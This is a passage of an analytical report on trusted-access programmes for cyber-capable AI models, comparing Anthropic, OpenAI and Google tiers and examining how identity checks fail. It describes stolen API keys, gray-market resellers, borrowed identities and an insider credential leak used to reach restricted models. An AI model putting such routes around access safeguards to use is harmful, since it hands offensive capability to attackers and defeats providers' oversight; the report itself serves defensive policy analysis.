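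A week later Anthropic released the model in two versions. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported the launch of Claude Fable 5, a public version with safeguards against hacking and dangerous biology. Claude Mythos 5, which lacks some of those safeguards, went to approved organisations. Anthropic has kept this arrangement in later releases. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two are the same underlying model, so they differ only in their safeguards and in who may use them.

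*Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reported that, soon after the split, the US government barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to Mythos 5 or Fable 5 because it feared that users could get around the safeguards. Anthropic responded by disabling both models worldwide. Two weeks after the order, the Commerce Department let it restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" but kept the restrictions on Fable 5. Mythos 5 came back first even though it has fewer safeguards, presumably because officials knew who would be using it. At the government's request, OpenAI also limited its first preview of GPT‑5.6 to partners the government had approved. Anthropic has since restored public access to Fable 5 (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5.2*).

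Anthropic also shared some of the benefits of Mythos without giving people the model itself. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that direct access poses the greatest risk because it lets a malicious user steer the model towards harmful work. From August, business customers could have Mythos 5 scan code they owned and receive a list of flaws with suggested fixes. They had no way to give the model instructions, so they couldn't ask it to write an exploit. This design makes it less important to judge customers' motives correctly, although a list of unfixed flaws would still be useful to anyone who had obtained another company's code.

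### The Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic's other route was the Cyber Verification Program, which originally offered a single level of reduced safeguards on Opus and Sonnet models. In October 2026, Anthropic divided the program into three tiers and added Mythos to all of them. How freely Mythos answers now depends on the tier.

Defense Access covers work such as responding to incidents, analysing malware and confirming reported flaws. Red Team Access adds authorised penetration testing and the development of exploits and other offensive tools. Specialized Access, the top tier, is for authorised testing of systems whose failure could endanger many people or disrupt an economy, such as power grids, flight operating systems and interbank transfer systems. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* recommends Defense Access for most operators of critical infrastructure, and running a power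 grid doesn't qualify a company for Specialized Access.

Individuals can apply only for Defense Access. They need a paid plan, an original government photo ID and a description of their security work, and Anthropic may also ask for a live selfie. Anthropic aims to decide within two days. In April only about 50 organisations could use Mythos Preview, but by December an independent researcher with a passport could apply for a newer version with safeguards set for defensive work. By contrast, joining Daybreak Blue does not reduce how often OpenAI's newest models refuse an individual's requests.

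An organisation must give its legal name, address and registration number. For Red Team Access, it must also show that it does red-team work, and the evidence required depends on the type of organisation. An established testing firm can provide a recognised accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a flaw. A smaller firm without such proof needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with offensive security certificates, and a recent report, contract or client reference. A company with its own testing team must show that it has a serious security programme, identify the team and its leader, and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance.

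Anthropic prefers evidence it can check for itself, such as an entry in a public register, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. The name on each document has to match the applicant's. Anthropic aims to decide Red Team applications in two weeks, but high demand has made decisions slower. An applicant who qualifies only for a lower tier gets that tier while Anthropic reviews the rest of the application. A rejected applicant can reapply after seven days.

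An organisation that passes these checks may still be refused because of where it operates or whom it works for. Anthropic said in the October 2026 version of its *Cyber Verification Program* that it also considers whether an organisation's main business fits the programme's defensive purpose, and whether the law where the organisation operates could force it to hand over its access. Anthropic is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers, because the capabilities are more likely to be passed on or put to another use. Government testing teams can still apply for Red Team Access.

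Anthropic and the US government together conduct an in-depth review of every organisation that applies for Specialized Access. The applicant must show that it has permission to test critical systems and explain which tasks it can't do with Red Team Access. Anthropic sets no target for how long the review takes. It doesn't publish how it and the government divide the work, or say whether the government can veto an applicant that Anthropic wants to admit. Existing Glasswing members move into this tier and don't need new approval for current models.

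Every tier prohibits some activities, including extortion, mass destruction of data, attacks that knock services offline, and physical damage. A team with Specialized Access may look for ways into a power grid's controls but may not use them to cause a blackout. The programme doesn't change Anthropic's safeguards on other subjects, such as biology.

As with Daybreak, approval normally covers only an organisation's internal work. A security firm that wants to use the models for its clients needs separate approval for each service. In the simplest arrangement, the firm's own staff operate the model and give the client a finished report. Anthropic also accepts applications for some defensive products whose users can't direct the model or see its raw output, but not yet for products that let customers prompt the model themselves.

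### Google's programme and a comparison

In July 2026, Google reserved a model called Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber for governments and trusted partners but did not say how it would select them, according to TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* (2026). In September, Google launched the Fairwind Program with a newer model, Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber. According to Flynn's *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (2026), the program had more than 650 partners at launch and gave priority to governments, operators of critical infrastructure and major technology platforms.

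Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* describes background checks that cover an applicant's security history and record of ethical conduct. Member organisations may give access only to their internal security teams, and they must track how employees use that access. Google says more than its competitors about how a member should supervise its staff, but less about what an applicant has to prove.

| | Daybreak | Cyber Verification Program | Fairwind Program |
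|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
| Levels above standard access | Blue; Red; separate approval for GPT‑6 Cyber | Defense; Red Team; Specialized | No published tiers |
| Individuals | Blue only | Defense only | Organisations only |
| Main restricted models | GPT‑5.6‑Cyber and GPT‑6 Cyber, in Red | Mythos, with safeguards that vary by tier | Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber |
| Limits on users | Administrator selects people or projects | Up to 75 for Red Team and 25 for Specialized; no default limit for Defense | Internal security teams |
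| Work for outside customers | Separate partner scheme | Separate approval for each service or product | No sharing or resale of access |
| Published role for the US government in current approvals | None | Joint review of Specialized applicants | None |

OpenAI and Anthropic both let verified individuals do defensive work with fewer refusals, but reserve the tiers meant for attacking live systems for organisations. This restriction makes sense if organisations are easier to investigate and have more to lose, but it excludes skilled people who work alone. Google doesn't offer individuals a tier, although any of its cloud customers can use its code-repair agent with generally available models.

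### What a check establishes and what it infers

Identity checks are most reliable at matching a person to a document. If the ID is genuine and the live selfie matches the photograph, the applicant is probably the person named on it. A registration number shows that a company exists, and an email address at the company's domain helps connect the applicant to it. Anthropic also asks customers who reach its models through a cloud provider to run a command that proves they administer the cloud account. These checks give the provider good evidence about the person, the organisation and the account, but it still has to infer what the applicant intends to do.

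Professional evidence supports that inference indirectly. A penetration testing certificate shows that its holder knows how to break into systems, but a dishonest tester can have the same skill. A public record of reporting flaws responsibly for years is better evidence of character, because it shows how someone behaves when they find a flaw and gives them a reputation to protect. The rule that a small firm's registration must be at least a year old stops a criminal from applying through a newly created company, though it isn't evidence of honesty.

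Some of the required evidence consists of promises. Red Team applicants to Anthropic attest that they run background checks on staff and control the devices they work on, and OpenAI's members also sign legal attestations. A false statement gives the provider grounds to remove the member, and perhaps to sue. That may deter a company with assets and a reputation to lose, but is unlikely to deter an intelligence service.

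Permission to test a particular system is even harder to establish. In May, OpenAI wrote that wider access would require more confidence in who is using a model, what systems they are targeting and whether the work is authorised. An identity check mainly addresses the first of these. Anthropic may see a redacted report from an earlier test, and it asks in-house teams to confirm that they get approval before each new one. Neither company describes requiring members to prove they have permission for each new target before the model starts work. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes the model as trained to stay within the scope researchers set. This should help when an agent might otherwise exceed its instructions, but if a user lies about which systems they may test, the agent will follow that false scope.

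A provider verifies a person or organisation before granting access, but later requests come from whoever controls the account. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore require members to secure their logins with measures such as hardware keys and short-lived API keys. OpenAI also accepts API requests to GPT‑6 Cyber only from approved network addresses. These measures make an account harder to steal, but they can't detect an authorised employee who misuses it.

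Access tiers differ in how closely the identity check is tied to the individual user. Anthropic lets Red Team and Specialized members add only people from the team named in their application. On its Team plan, which is eligible only for Defense Access, approval automatically covers every user in the organisation. A new employee there can get the reduced safeguards on their first day, based on Anthropic's check of the employer.

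## Where identity checks fail

In most of the published failures, attackers never faced a provider's identity check. They used someone else's access by stealing a key, buying time on another customer's account, or going through a company that worked with the provider. In other cases, the provider checked but either accepted a false identity or correctly identified someone who went on to do harm. No single fix would address all of these failures, and better identity documents would not stop people who do harm after being correctly identified.

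### Stolen keys

Anthropic reports that the politically motivated hacker's month-long campaign ran entirely on stolen API keys and that its traffic blended in with that of the keys' owners. Suspected ShinyHunters affiliates picked up keys as a by-product of several intrusions, sometimes from a company's software supplier, and switched their own attacks to those keys. They used one victim's key for roughly three weeks, during which they broke into a French retail chain, probed an identity platform and continued attacking a nonprofit they had already breached.

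These thefts mean a provider can't assume that whoever uses an account is the customer it checked. Software must be able to use an API key with nobody present, so the provider has no natural point to ask for a passport or a selfie.

Anthropic describes what a thief gains from stolen AI access as loot, compute and cover. The access is loot because the thief can resell it, and a thief who sells a copy of a key can keep using it until somebody cancels it. Some criminal groups now steal AI access as their only objective. The thief also gets compute at the owner's expense, which matters to someone who wants to run many agents around the clock.

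Stolen keys damage identity checks most by hiding who is making the requests. The provider's records attribute the thief's requests to the key's owner, so an investigation starts with the wrong company, and a company with a good reputation may not attract suspicion for some time. If the owner belongs to a trusted-access programme, the thief could also get the reduced safeguards that the owner earned through verification. Anthropic doesn't say whether any of the stolen keys had such privileges, but the possibility is a good reason to protect trusted-access accounts more tightly than ordinary ones.

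OpenAI gave existing individual members of Daybreak until 1 October 2026 to move to a stricter form of sign-in, which turns off passwords, codes sent by email or text message, and the usual account recovery by email. This makes a login much harder to steal, but a member who loses every sign-in method and recovery key may lose the account permanently. The stricter sign-in doesn't protect an API key, because software uses the key without anybody signing in.

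For keys, the more useful fix is to limit what each one can reach. An organisation switches Daybreak on for particular projects, and a key stolen from any other project is still subject to the standard safeguards. GPT‑6 Cyber accepts API requests only from network addresses that have been approved, so a stolen key isn't enough on its own, although this OpenAI rule does less against an intruder who already controls a machine inside the owner's network. Keys that expire quickly also give a thief less time to use them.

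Providers can't fix this alone. The keys in these cases came from customers or their suppliers, and Anthropic says the attackers never compromised its own systems. It wants companies to protect AI keys as seriously as their production credentials. Many companies probably still think of a key as a kind of billing code, but a thief can use it to attack other people in the company's name.

### Customers behind the customer

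A provider can verify who holds an account without knowing who is using the model. Unauthorised resellers acquire accounts, possibly under fictitious identities, and relay other people's requests through them. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* describes a network that includes bulk buyers of accounts, dealers in unused quotas, and relay services whose accounts look legitimate but may not be.

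Anthropic traced one recently created account to a reseller serving more than a dozen unrelated customers, who together exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. The account drew attention because one customer was drafting a grant application for virus research. The provider sees the activity of all a reseller's customers under one name, so if one of them were an attacker, a worrying pattern in that person's requests would be harder to spot. Banning the account would cut off every customer without revealing which one prompted the ban.

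Most people who buy access from resellers are presumably not attackers. Anthropic doesn't offer its models in China, for example, so a programmer there may turn to a reseller just to write software. But this ordinary demand keeps the resellers in business and makes attackers harder to spot among their customers.

Relay services don't always provide the model a buyer paid for. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese grey market sells Claude API access at 90 percent off* reports an audit of 17 of these services by researchers at the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security, who found widespread model substitution. Access sold as Gemini 2.5 scored 37% on a medical benchmark, while the official version scored nearly 84%. An attacker who pays for a leading model may therefore get a much weaker one. The relay's operator also collects every prompt and response, and so holds a full record of the attacker's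 crime.

Anthropic found that one group selling discounted Claude access was passing its customers' requests to a different model. The group's software also stole the customers' own Anthropic credentials to sell to other resellers.

Honest companies also stand between providers and users. A software vendor that builds products on AI models holds the keys that connect those products to the models, often from more than one provider, so a single break-in can expose access on which many customers depend. One Russian-speaking extortion group, which had earlier attacked hotel-booking and financial platforms, got into an AI vendor's automated testing environment and took production keys for several providers' models. It then used the keys, in effect at the vendor's expense, to continue attacking the vendor, along with unrelated targets.

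The rules against passing on access are meant to keep the higher tiers out of such chains. OpenAI also tells organisations that serve the public through its API to enable Daybreak only in internal projects, so that customers' requests are never handled under the reduced safeguards. A thief can still steal a vendor's ordinary keys, but this limits what the thief can do with them.

To stop resellers, Anthropic tries to link suspicious accounts to the organisation behind them instead of banning accounts one at a time. This probably works best on large operations, because a small reseller could look much like a busy software company. Resale should be easier to notice in the higher tiers, where a team that Anthropic has approved for 75 users has no good reason to produce the traffic of thousands.

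### False and borrowed identities

Customers sometimes lie when a provider asks who they are. According to Anthropic, relay services create thousands of accounts using false identities and fake or stolen payment cards. It attributes the largest campaign it has measured to operators affiliated with the Chinese technology company Alibaba, who were collecting Claude's answers to train rival models. The campaign used more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts at its peak. After Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, the operators quickly moved their traffic to another. In a separate case, the Chinese company Moonshot AI used a network of 5,380 fraudulent accounts that appeared to be mostly in Singapore and Japan.

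These campaigns weren't cyberattacks, and all of them targeted generally available models. Anthropic asks some users of those models to verify their identity when it sees signs of abuse, which suggests that it asks for much less when they sign up. Someone who can open thousands of throwaway accounts can't necessarily produce the evidence that Red Team Access requires. The number of accounts is therefore good evidence that ordinary sign-up checks are weak, but it is of little use for estimating how often an impostor would get into a trusted-access programme.

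A borrowed identity is harder to catch than an invented one. The document is genuine and the face matches it, but someone else will use the account. Some people lend or sell their identity, while others don't realise what they are taking part in. The extortion group that stole the AI vendor's keys had also defeated identity checks at exchanges and online marketplaces. In some of its frauds, real people completed a genuine check and the group captured the verified session.

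A live selfie is a sensible defence against someone using another person's passport. It does nothing when the passport's owner completes the check on behalf of someone else, because the face matches the passport even though the owner isn't the person who will use the account.

A stranger can easily hold up a passport for someone else, so providers can ask for evidence that is harder to lend, such as a professional record that others can confirm or an email address at an established company. They can also check again later, since someone who paid for a stranger's help once may not be able to find that stranger a second time. Anthropic, for example, can require users to verify their identity when it detects signs of resale or of use from a country it doesn't serve, and it bans accounts that fail. An organised supplier of identities could plan for repeat checks, but it would have to keep more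 people available and would presumably charge more.

### How outsiders reached Mythos Preview

A few people in a private online forum began using Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced it. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) first reported this two weeks later, citing documents and a person familiar with the matter. The reporters also saw screenshots and a live demonstration of the model.

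One member of the group worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), and the group reportedly got in with that person's credentials, so nobody had to pose as a bank or a power company. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026) adds that the group found where the model was hosted by making an educated guess. Anthropic's careful choice of Project Glasswing members couldn't prevent this because the weak point was a company working for Anthropic.

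The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* reports that the group used Mythos for harmless tasks, such as building simple websites, and also had access to other unreleased Anthropic models. The claim that the tasks were harmless comes from Bloomberg's unnamed source and may well be true, but nobody outside Anthropic and the vendor could check it against the logs.

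Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a vendor's environment and had found no evidence that the activity had spread beyond that environment or affected its core systems. This was reassuring about Anthropic's network, but most outsiders were more worried about what the group had done with the model. VKTR noted in late April that Anthropic had not confirmed how the group got in, whether it still had access, or whether it had used any of the model's offensive capabilities. In June, *China may have accessed Mythos* (2026) reported that the group had used the model for two weeks before Anthropic discovered the breach and cut it off. Bloomberg's story also appeared two weeks after the launch, so Anthropic may have learned of the breach from journalists.

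The Next Web describes the incident as a failure of vendor security as much as of model governance. That is fair, although the provider chooses its vendors and decides what their staff can access. In Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, the security executive David Lindner argued that a leak was bound to happen because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access.

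Simple arithmetic supports Lindner. Suppose 5,000 people can use a restricted model and each has a 1 in 5,000 chance of leaking access in a given year. The chance that at least one of them leaks it is about 63%. With 20,000 people it is about 98%, even though no individual has become less trustworthy. These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that each person's behaviour is independent of everyone else's. Better controls could lower the risk for everybody, but a programme that keeps adding members has to keep improving its controls to stay as safe as it was.

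Lindner also told Quiroz-Gutierrez that if a random online forum had got in, China must have done so already. This was a guess, but two months later US officials reportedly suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos 5. An unnamed source in Washington Examiner's *Anthropic export limits tied to suspected Chinese access* (2026) claimed that this suspicion was part of the reason officials had restricted Anthropic's models. James (2026), in *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier*, identified SK Telecom, South Korea's largest mobile operator, as the company at the centre of the controversy. It was one of the roughly 150 organisations that Anthropic added to Glasswing in early June, and it lost its access days before the government's order.

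서 (2026) reported for a Korean news site, in *앤트로픽 AI 수출통제에 韓 통신사 의혹…통신3사 "연관 없다"*, that SK Telecom denied any connection with China. The White House did not confirm the suspicion when it surfaced, and Anthropic said the government never mentioned China in their discussions of the export controls. This evidence does not justify concluding that a partner leaked the model.

The government's order to bar foreign nationals also exposed a limit of checking organisations, since an identity check gives a provider only the information it thought to ask for beforehand. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), Anthropic shut off access for every customer to make sure it complied. It knew which organisations had Mythos, but presumably not the nationality of every employee who used it, and it would have known even less about the public users of Fable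 5.

The extortion group that stole the AI vendor's keys wanted a Claude model that Anthropic hadn't yet released, an aim similar to the forum group's. Anthropic reports that the group attacked roughly thirty AI companies in about four days, repeating an approach that had worked once and adjusting it slightly for each target. It tried more than a dozen ways to reach the model, and all failed.

A few curious people succeeded where determined criminals failed, most likely because the first group started with an insider. A vendor's stolen keys give a thief whatever access that vendor has, and presumably none of the keys the criminals took worked for the unreleased model. If so, the best protection for such a model is to give very few vendors access and limit what each of their employees can reach. Stricter customer checks would have stopped neither group, since neither applied to become a customer.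 This comparison is limited because the account of the failed attempts comes from Anthropic, the company that fended them off, and it hasn't explained why they failed. Anthropic might have tightened its vendors' access after April, or the criminals might have picked the wrong thirty companies.

### The right person with the wrong intentions

One of the attackers whom Anthropic links to ShinyHunters used Claude while stealing data from thousands of organisations through a shared software supplier. The same attacker claimed to have collected $2,000 and $5,000 from two other companies in legitimate bug bounties, the rewards that companies pay outsiders for reporting flaws. The attacker had also broken into both companies and extorted them.

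The claim comes from the attacker, and Anthropic doesn't say that it confirmed the payments or suggest that the attacker ever applied to a trusted-access programme. But if the claim is true, the attacker had a record that would have counted in an applicant's favour, and every document in the application could have been genuine. Checking for permission might not have helped either, because a company that offers bounties invites strangers to look for flaws within certain rules, so some of the searching may have been allowed. The crime was what the attacker did with the access afterwards, which a check at sign-up could not have examined.

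The former security intern in the Chinese-speaking espionage group is a similar case. The student was also interviewing for an offensive security job at another company and, on paper, looked like a promising young professional. Anthropic's rules would have excluded the student for being in China, but that restriction would not have stopped a student in a supported country with the same record and plans.

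People also change. An employee who was honest when a company applied for access may later be angry about a dismissal or short of money. Repeating the identity check would not detect this, because it would correctly confirm the same identity.

Requiring more documents adds work for every honest applicant but tends to bring smaller and smaller gains against deliberate attackers. Each new requirement removes the attackers who can't meet it, so those who remain are increasingly people with real names, real employers and good records, whom the next document is least likely to catch.

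Where identity checks fail, providers need evidence about what a person does. A provider could, for instance, ask to see the client's written permission before each penetration test. That would catch some people who have no client, but a determined liar could forge a letter, and honest testers would lose time on every job. The provider can also monitor account activity after approval.

Anthropic has reached much the same conclusion in biology, where it also struggles to tell harmful research from useful research. It argues that safe access will require evidence about accounts and institutions, and enough stored data to identify misuse. On that view, supervision should continue after a user passes an identity check.

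### What the checks still achieve

Identity checks make misuse harder, but more so for some models than others. Resellers advertise generally available models at a discount, so an attacker may pay less for one than an honest customer does. The main drawback for the attacker is the risk of getting a cheap substitute, having their plans recorded or losing their own credentials. Restricted models seem to be much harder to get. The extortion group tried hard to access an unreleased model but failed.

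In the cases it published in September, Anthropic found no misuse of Fable or Mythos models apart from one attempt to copy a model's abilities. This is encouraging, but identity checks can't fully explain it. Anyone could buy access to Fable for part of the period these cases cover, so its safeguards must have helped prevent misuse, and Mythos had few users of any kind.

The checks probably also deter casual abusers. Someone who is merely curious whether an agent could get into a neighbour's network has to use their own name or take the trouble and risk of using someone else's. Most such people have little at stake and would presumably give up. But nobody has published a count of would-be attackers who stopped at the sign-up page, and they would be hard to count because people who abandon an application don't usually explain why.

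A verified name also gives the provider someone to hold responsible. Even after a theft, the provider can use the name to contact the victim. The victim can cancel the key and look for the intruder in its own systems, which the provider can't do. In the ShinyHunters cases, Anthropic contacted victims as well as the authorities.

Finally, knowing a customer's identity gives the provider a basis for revoking access and makes a ban harder to get around. The operators linked to Alibaba could move to new accounts after a ban because nothing of value was tied to the old ones, whereas a security firm would need new references and a new reputation. The provider can also revoke one customer's access without affecting the others. When SK Telecom lost its access to Mythos in June, the other Glasswing members kept theirs until the government's order days later.

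## How much the restricted tiers hold back

Even if the identity checks never failed and only honest professionals reached the restricted models, attackers would still have every other model. They would lose only the extra capability a restricted model offers over the best alternative available to them, and only for as long as that advantage lasted.

The best alternative varies by attacker. It may be a generally available model, which is capable but refuses some of the work, or an open-weight model, which refuses little but is usually less capable. An intelligence service may have staff skilled enough to work without either.

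Suppose, for illustration, that a criminal group attacks 100 organisations a month. It would break into 4 of them without AI, 10 with the best alternative, and 16 with the restricted model. The restricted model's uplift is 12 breaches a month, but withholding it prevents only 6, because the group can achieve the other 6 with the alternative. If an equally good open-weight model comes out after five months, restriction prevents 30 breaches in total. If the alternative instead catches up steadily over the five months, the total is about 15.

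Nobody has real figures to replace these, but there is evidence about what attackers can do with the models they already have and how quickly those models catch up with the restricted ones.

### From chatbots to agents

The American research organisation RAND has tested what people without much expertise can do with AI. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates models, commissioned the first trial, which ran from September 2025 to January 2026. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes how 157 participants attempted three practice attacks, each a complete chain of tasks. Half could use leading AI models of the time, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and the other half worked without AI.

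In the trial, the AI made little measurable difference. It raised the share of novices who finished the easiest attack by 18 percentage points, and the share of technically trained participants who did so by 5, but most of the trial's estimates were not statistically significant. Almost nobody completed the harder attacks, with or without AI. Novices gained most on the opening questions, which suggests that the AI helped them get started more than finish. Refusals also slowed people down. Half of the participants with AI met at least one refusal, and 40% of those participants needed three or more follow-ups.

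RAND then gave the same challenges to a coding agent, Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, which were both generally available. The agent solved every challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*). The human participants, who had up to eight hours and the chatbots of August 2025, had mostly failed at the harder challenges.

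Despite the paper's title, no novices took part in the second test. RAND's researchers ran the agent themselves, giving it plain instructions that contained no meaningful security knowledge and stepping in only when a process hung. This is good evidence that the agent supplied the expertise, but weaker evidence about real novices, who might not notice that a process had hung or might aim the agent at something hopeless. The second test also used newer models, an agent instead of a chatbot, and a researcher instead of a volunteer, so we can't tell from comparing the tests how much each change contributed.

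In judging whether restricting access works, who could buy the improved agent matters more than what caused the improvement. Anyone could buy it in April 2026, the month Anthropic decided to withhold Mythos Preview, so withholding Mythos did not keep this level of ability from attackers.

### What practice attacks leave out

RAND used capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Every challenge is designed to have a solution. No security team is watching, so clumsy attempts that would set off alarms in a real company have no consequences.

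A success therefore shows that an agent can find weaknesses and combine them into a working attack, but not that it could do so against people who notice the intrusion and block it. Sperisen and colleagues say that future tests need active defenders, and that tests of attack alone leave out any help AI gives defenders.

But many real networks aren't closely monitored either. The low-skilled attacker in the OALABS logs got into 14 companies with agents that were already behind the best. RAND considers it reasonable to assume that novices will very soon be able to exploit many unpatched systems, if they can't already. The practice results may be a fair guide to what an agent can do against a neglected network, but they probably overstate what it can do against a bank with security staff working overnight.

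RAND also saw one model build on another model's earlier progress against the same target, which saved time and money. An attacker could similarly benefit from a break-in that the victim had only partly cleaned up.

### The missing Fable and Mythos cases

Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable or Mythos models in the cases it published for December 2025 to August 2026. The attackers in those cases did serious damage using Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, which are all generally available. In one breach, attackers reached an airline's systems holding tens of millions of passenger records.

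The safeguards may have worked, as Anthropic says they greatly reduce the ability of these models to perform harmful cyber tasks. But attackers had little chance to misuse the models, because few organisations could use Mythos, and Fable was available for less than three of the nine months.

Another possibility is that attackers didn't need a better model. Most of them got in with stolen credentials, phishing and unpatched flaws, and a model that is good at finding new flaws is little help to someone who already has a password. But some criminals evidently did want more, since one extortion group went to great lengths to get access to an unreleased Claude model.

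Some misuse may also have gone undetected. The forum group reportedly kept its access to Mythos Preview for two weeks, even though the model had very few legitimate users to hide among at the time. The group's activity was apparently harmless, which made it less likely to be noticed than a break-in, but the episode still shows that a lack of detected cases doesn't prove that nobody had access.

The second explanation probably accounts for most of the pattern, because attackers already had methods that worked with cheaper models before Fable existed. The safeguards may also have turned some people away. Counting the attackers who tried Fable, ran into its safeguards and went back to Opus would help separate the two effects. Large-scale undetected misuse seems less likely, although a careful spy might leave little for Anthropic to find.

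None of this shows how much harm restriction prevented. The published cases show what attackers achieve with the alternative (the 10 breaches in the invented example), but not what they would achieve with the restricted model (the 16), because no known attacker has used it.

### How large the difference is

One way to estimate how much the restricted tiers hold back is to give restricted and public models the same task. Anthropic gave models 21 security fixes for Windows and asked each model to work backwards from the fix to the flaw. According to SecurityWeek, Mythos Preview produced code that crashed the system for 18 of the flaws, compared with 15 for Opus 4.8 and 13 each for Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6.

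A crash is only a step towards an attack. The restricted model, Mythos Preview, was clearly better than the public models in this test and turned eight of the flaws into full control of the machine. Anthropic says its public models can also build working exploits, though fewer, when it turns their safeguards off. An attacker with an ordinary account would do worse because the safeguards would be on.

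Bruce Schneier, a prominent security expert, goes further in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, saying it is "just not true" that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. If he means all other models, this is hard to reconcile with AISI's tests, which measured some of the largest jumps in ability the institute had ever seen from Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April. But the results partly support him, because a second company had made a comparable leap at about the same time. OpenAI also offered GPT-5.5 to the public with its standard safeguards, so from then on, much of what kept attackers from this level of ability was the safeguards on a public model rather than the limits on who could use a private one.

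### How far behind the open-weight models are

Safeguards on a provider's servers don't help once someone publishes an equally capable model for download. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) estimated how long that takes by matching each open-weight model to a closed model of equal ability and counting the months between their releases. It tested models on 70 short tasks, ranging from ones a technical non-expert could manage to ones that need more than ten years' experience, and on simulated company networks that an agent must work through from a first foothold. In October, Lee and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) made a similar comparison using an index of cyber ability from the research group Epoch AI. The newest study, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), came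 out in December and used three new networks with stronger security measures.

| Test | Open-weight model | Closed model it matched | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, short tasks | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| AISI, short tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| AISI, simulated network | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| Lee and Barry, cyber index | GLM-5.3 | Best closed models of the time | 6–7 months |
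| AISI, new simulated networks | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Mythos 5 | About 4 months to release, 5 to download |

All the open-weight models in the table come from Chinese companies. Estimates of how far open-weight models lag in general ability vary in much the same range. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average delay of four months since January 2026, while Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* (2026) reports an eight-month lag for DeepSeek V4, as estimated by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

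AISI had measured a delay of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The gap later narrowed and then, in the institute's view, broadly held steady. The danger can still rise while the gap stays the same, because the trailing models are now about as good at attacking networks as the ones Anthropic considered too risky to sell in the spring.

The delay also depends on the kind of work. When the British and American institutes tested the earlier Kimi K3 in July, it reached step 17 of a 32-step network attack on average, while the best American models reached 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts. The gap was much wider in writing exploits. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3 failed to run its own code through any of 41 browser flaws, whereas the best models succeeded with 20 on average. AISI's headline result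 for the newer Kimi concerns networks, so it doesn't show that the gap in writing exploits has closed. Restriction may still hold back the most in the development of new exploits.

The two institutes tested the American models with their safeguards switched off, which an ordinary customer can't do. But Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of AISI's tasks, and the testers didn't need to modify it. It may therefore already be more useful than Fable to someone planning an attack on a network, even though newer versions of Fable are more capable.

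Price is not much of an obstacle. Martin (2026) reported in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* that a successful simulated attack with Kimi K3.1 Pro cost about $42. In AISI's July tests, one long run cost roughly $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model got less far.

### Why account controls don't follow a download

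A downloaded model runs without contacting its developer's servers, so the developer can't check who is using it, screen their requests or ban them. The developer also can't take back the copies.

GLM-5.2's trained refusals offer little protection. CAISI found the model potentially more resistant to jailbreaks than other Chinese open-weight models it had tested, but noted that people who host such a model themselves can get around its safeguards, however strong they are.

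The largest open-weight models need expensive hardware, so many people rent it or pay a hosting company to run the model for them. These users still have accounts with a company that could check its customers and look for misuse. But an attacker who dislikes the company's rules can take the same model files to another host, which a Mythos user can't do.

Restricting a closed model affects the attackers NCSC has seen using cheap open models only by making the best model they can get a few months older than it might have been.

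### What defenders do with a head start

Those months can have lasting value if defenders use them, which is the reasoning behind Project Glasswing. In the invented example, restriction stopped helping after five months, when the open-weight model arrived. Suppose that by then defenders had used the restricted model to fix many of the flaws it could find, so that the group could breach only 12 organisations a month with the new model instead of 16. Those fixes would keep preventing 4 breaches a month after the restriction had stopped helping.

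Glasswing began in April and the files for Kimi K3.1 Pro came out in November, so the head start on AISI's network tests lasted about seven months. Before a flaw found in that time could be fixed on users' machines, someone had to confirm it, tell the software's maintainers, and write and release a fix, which users then had to install.

Companies that control their own code moved quickly. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems and rated 400 of them high or critical in severity.

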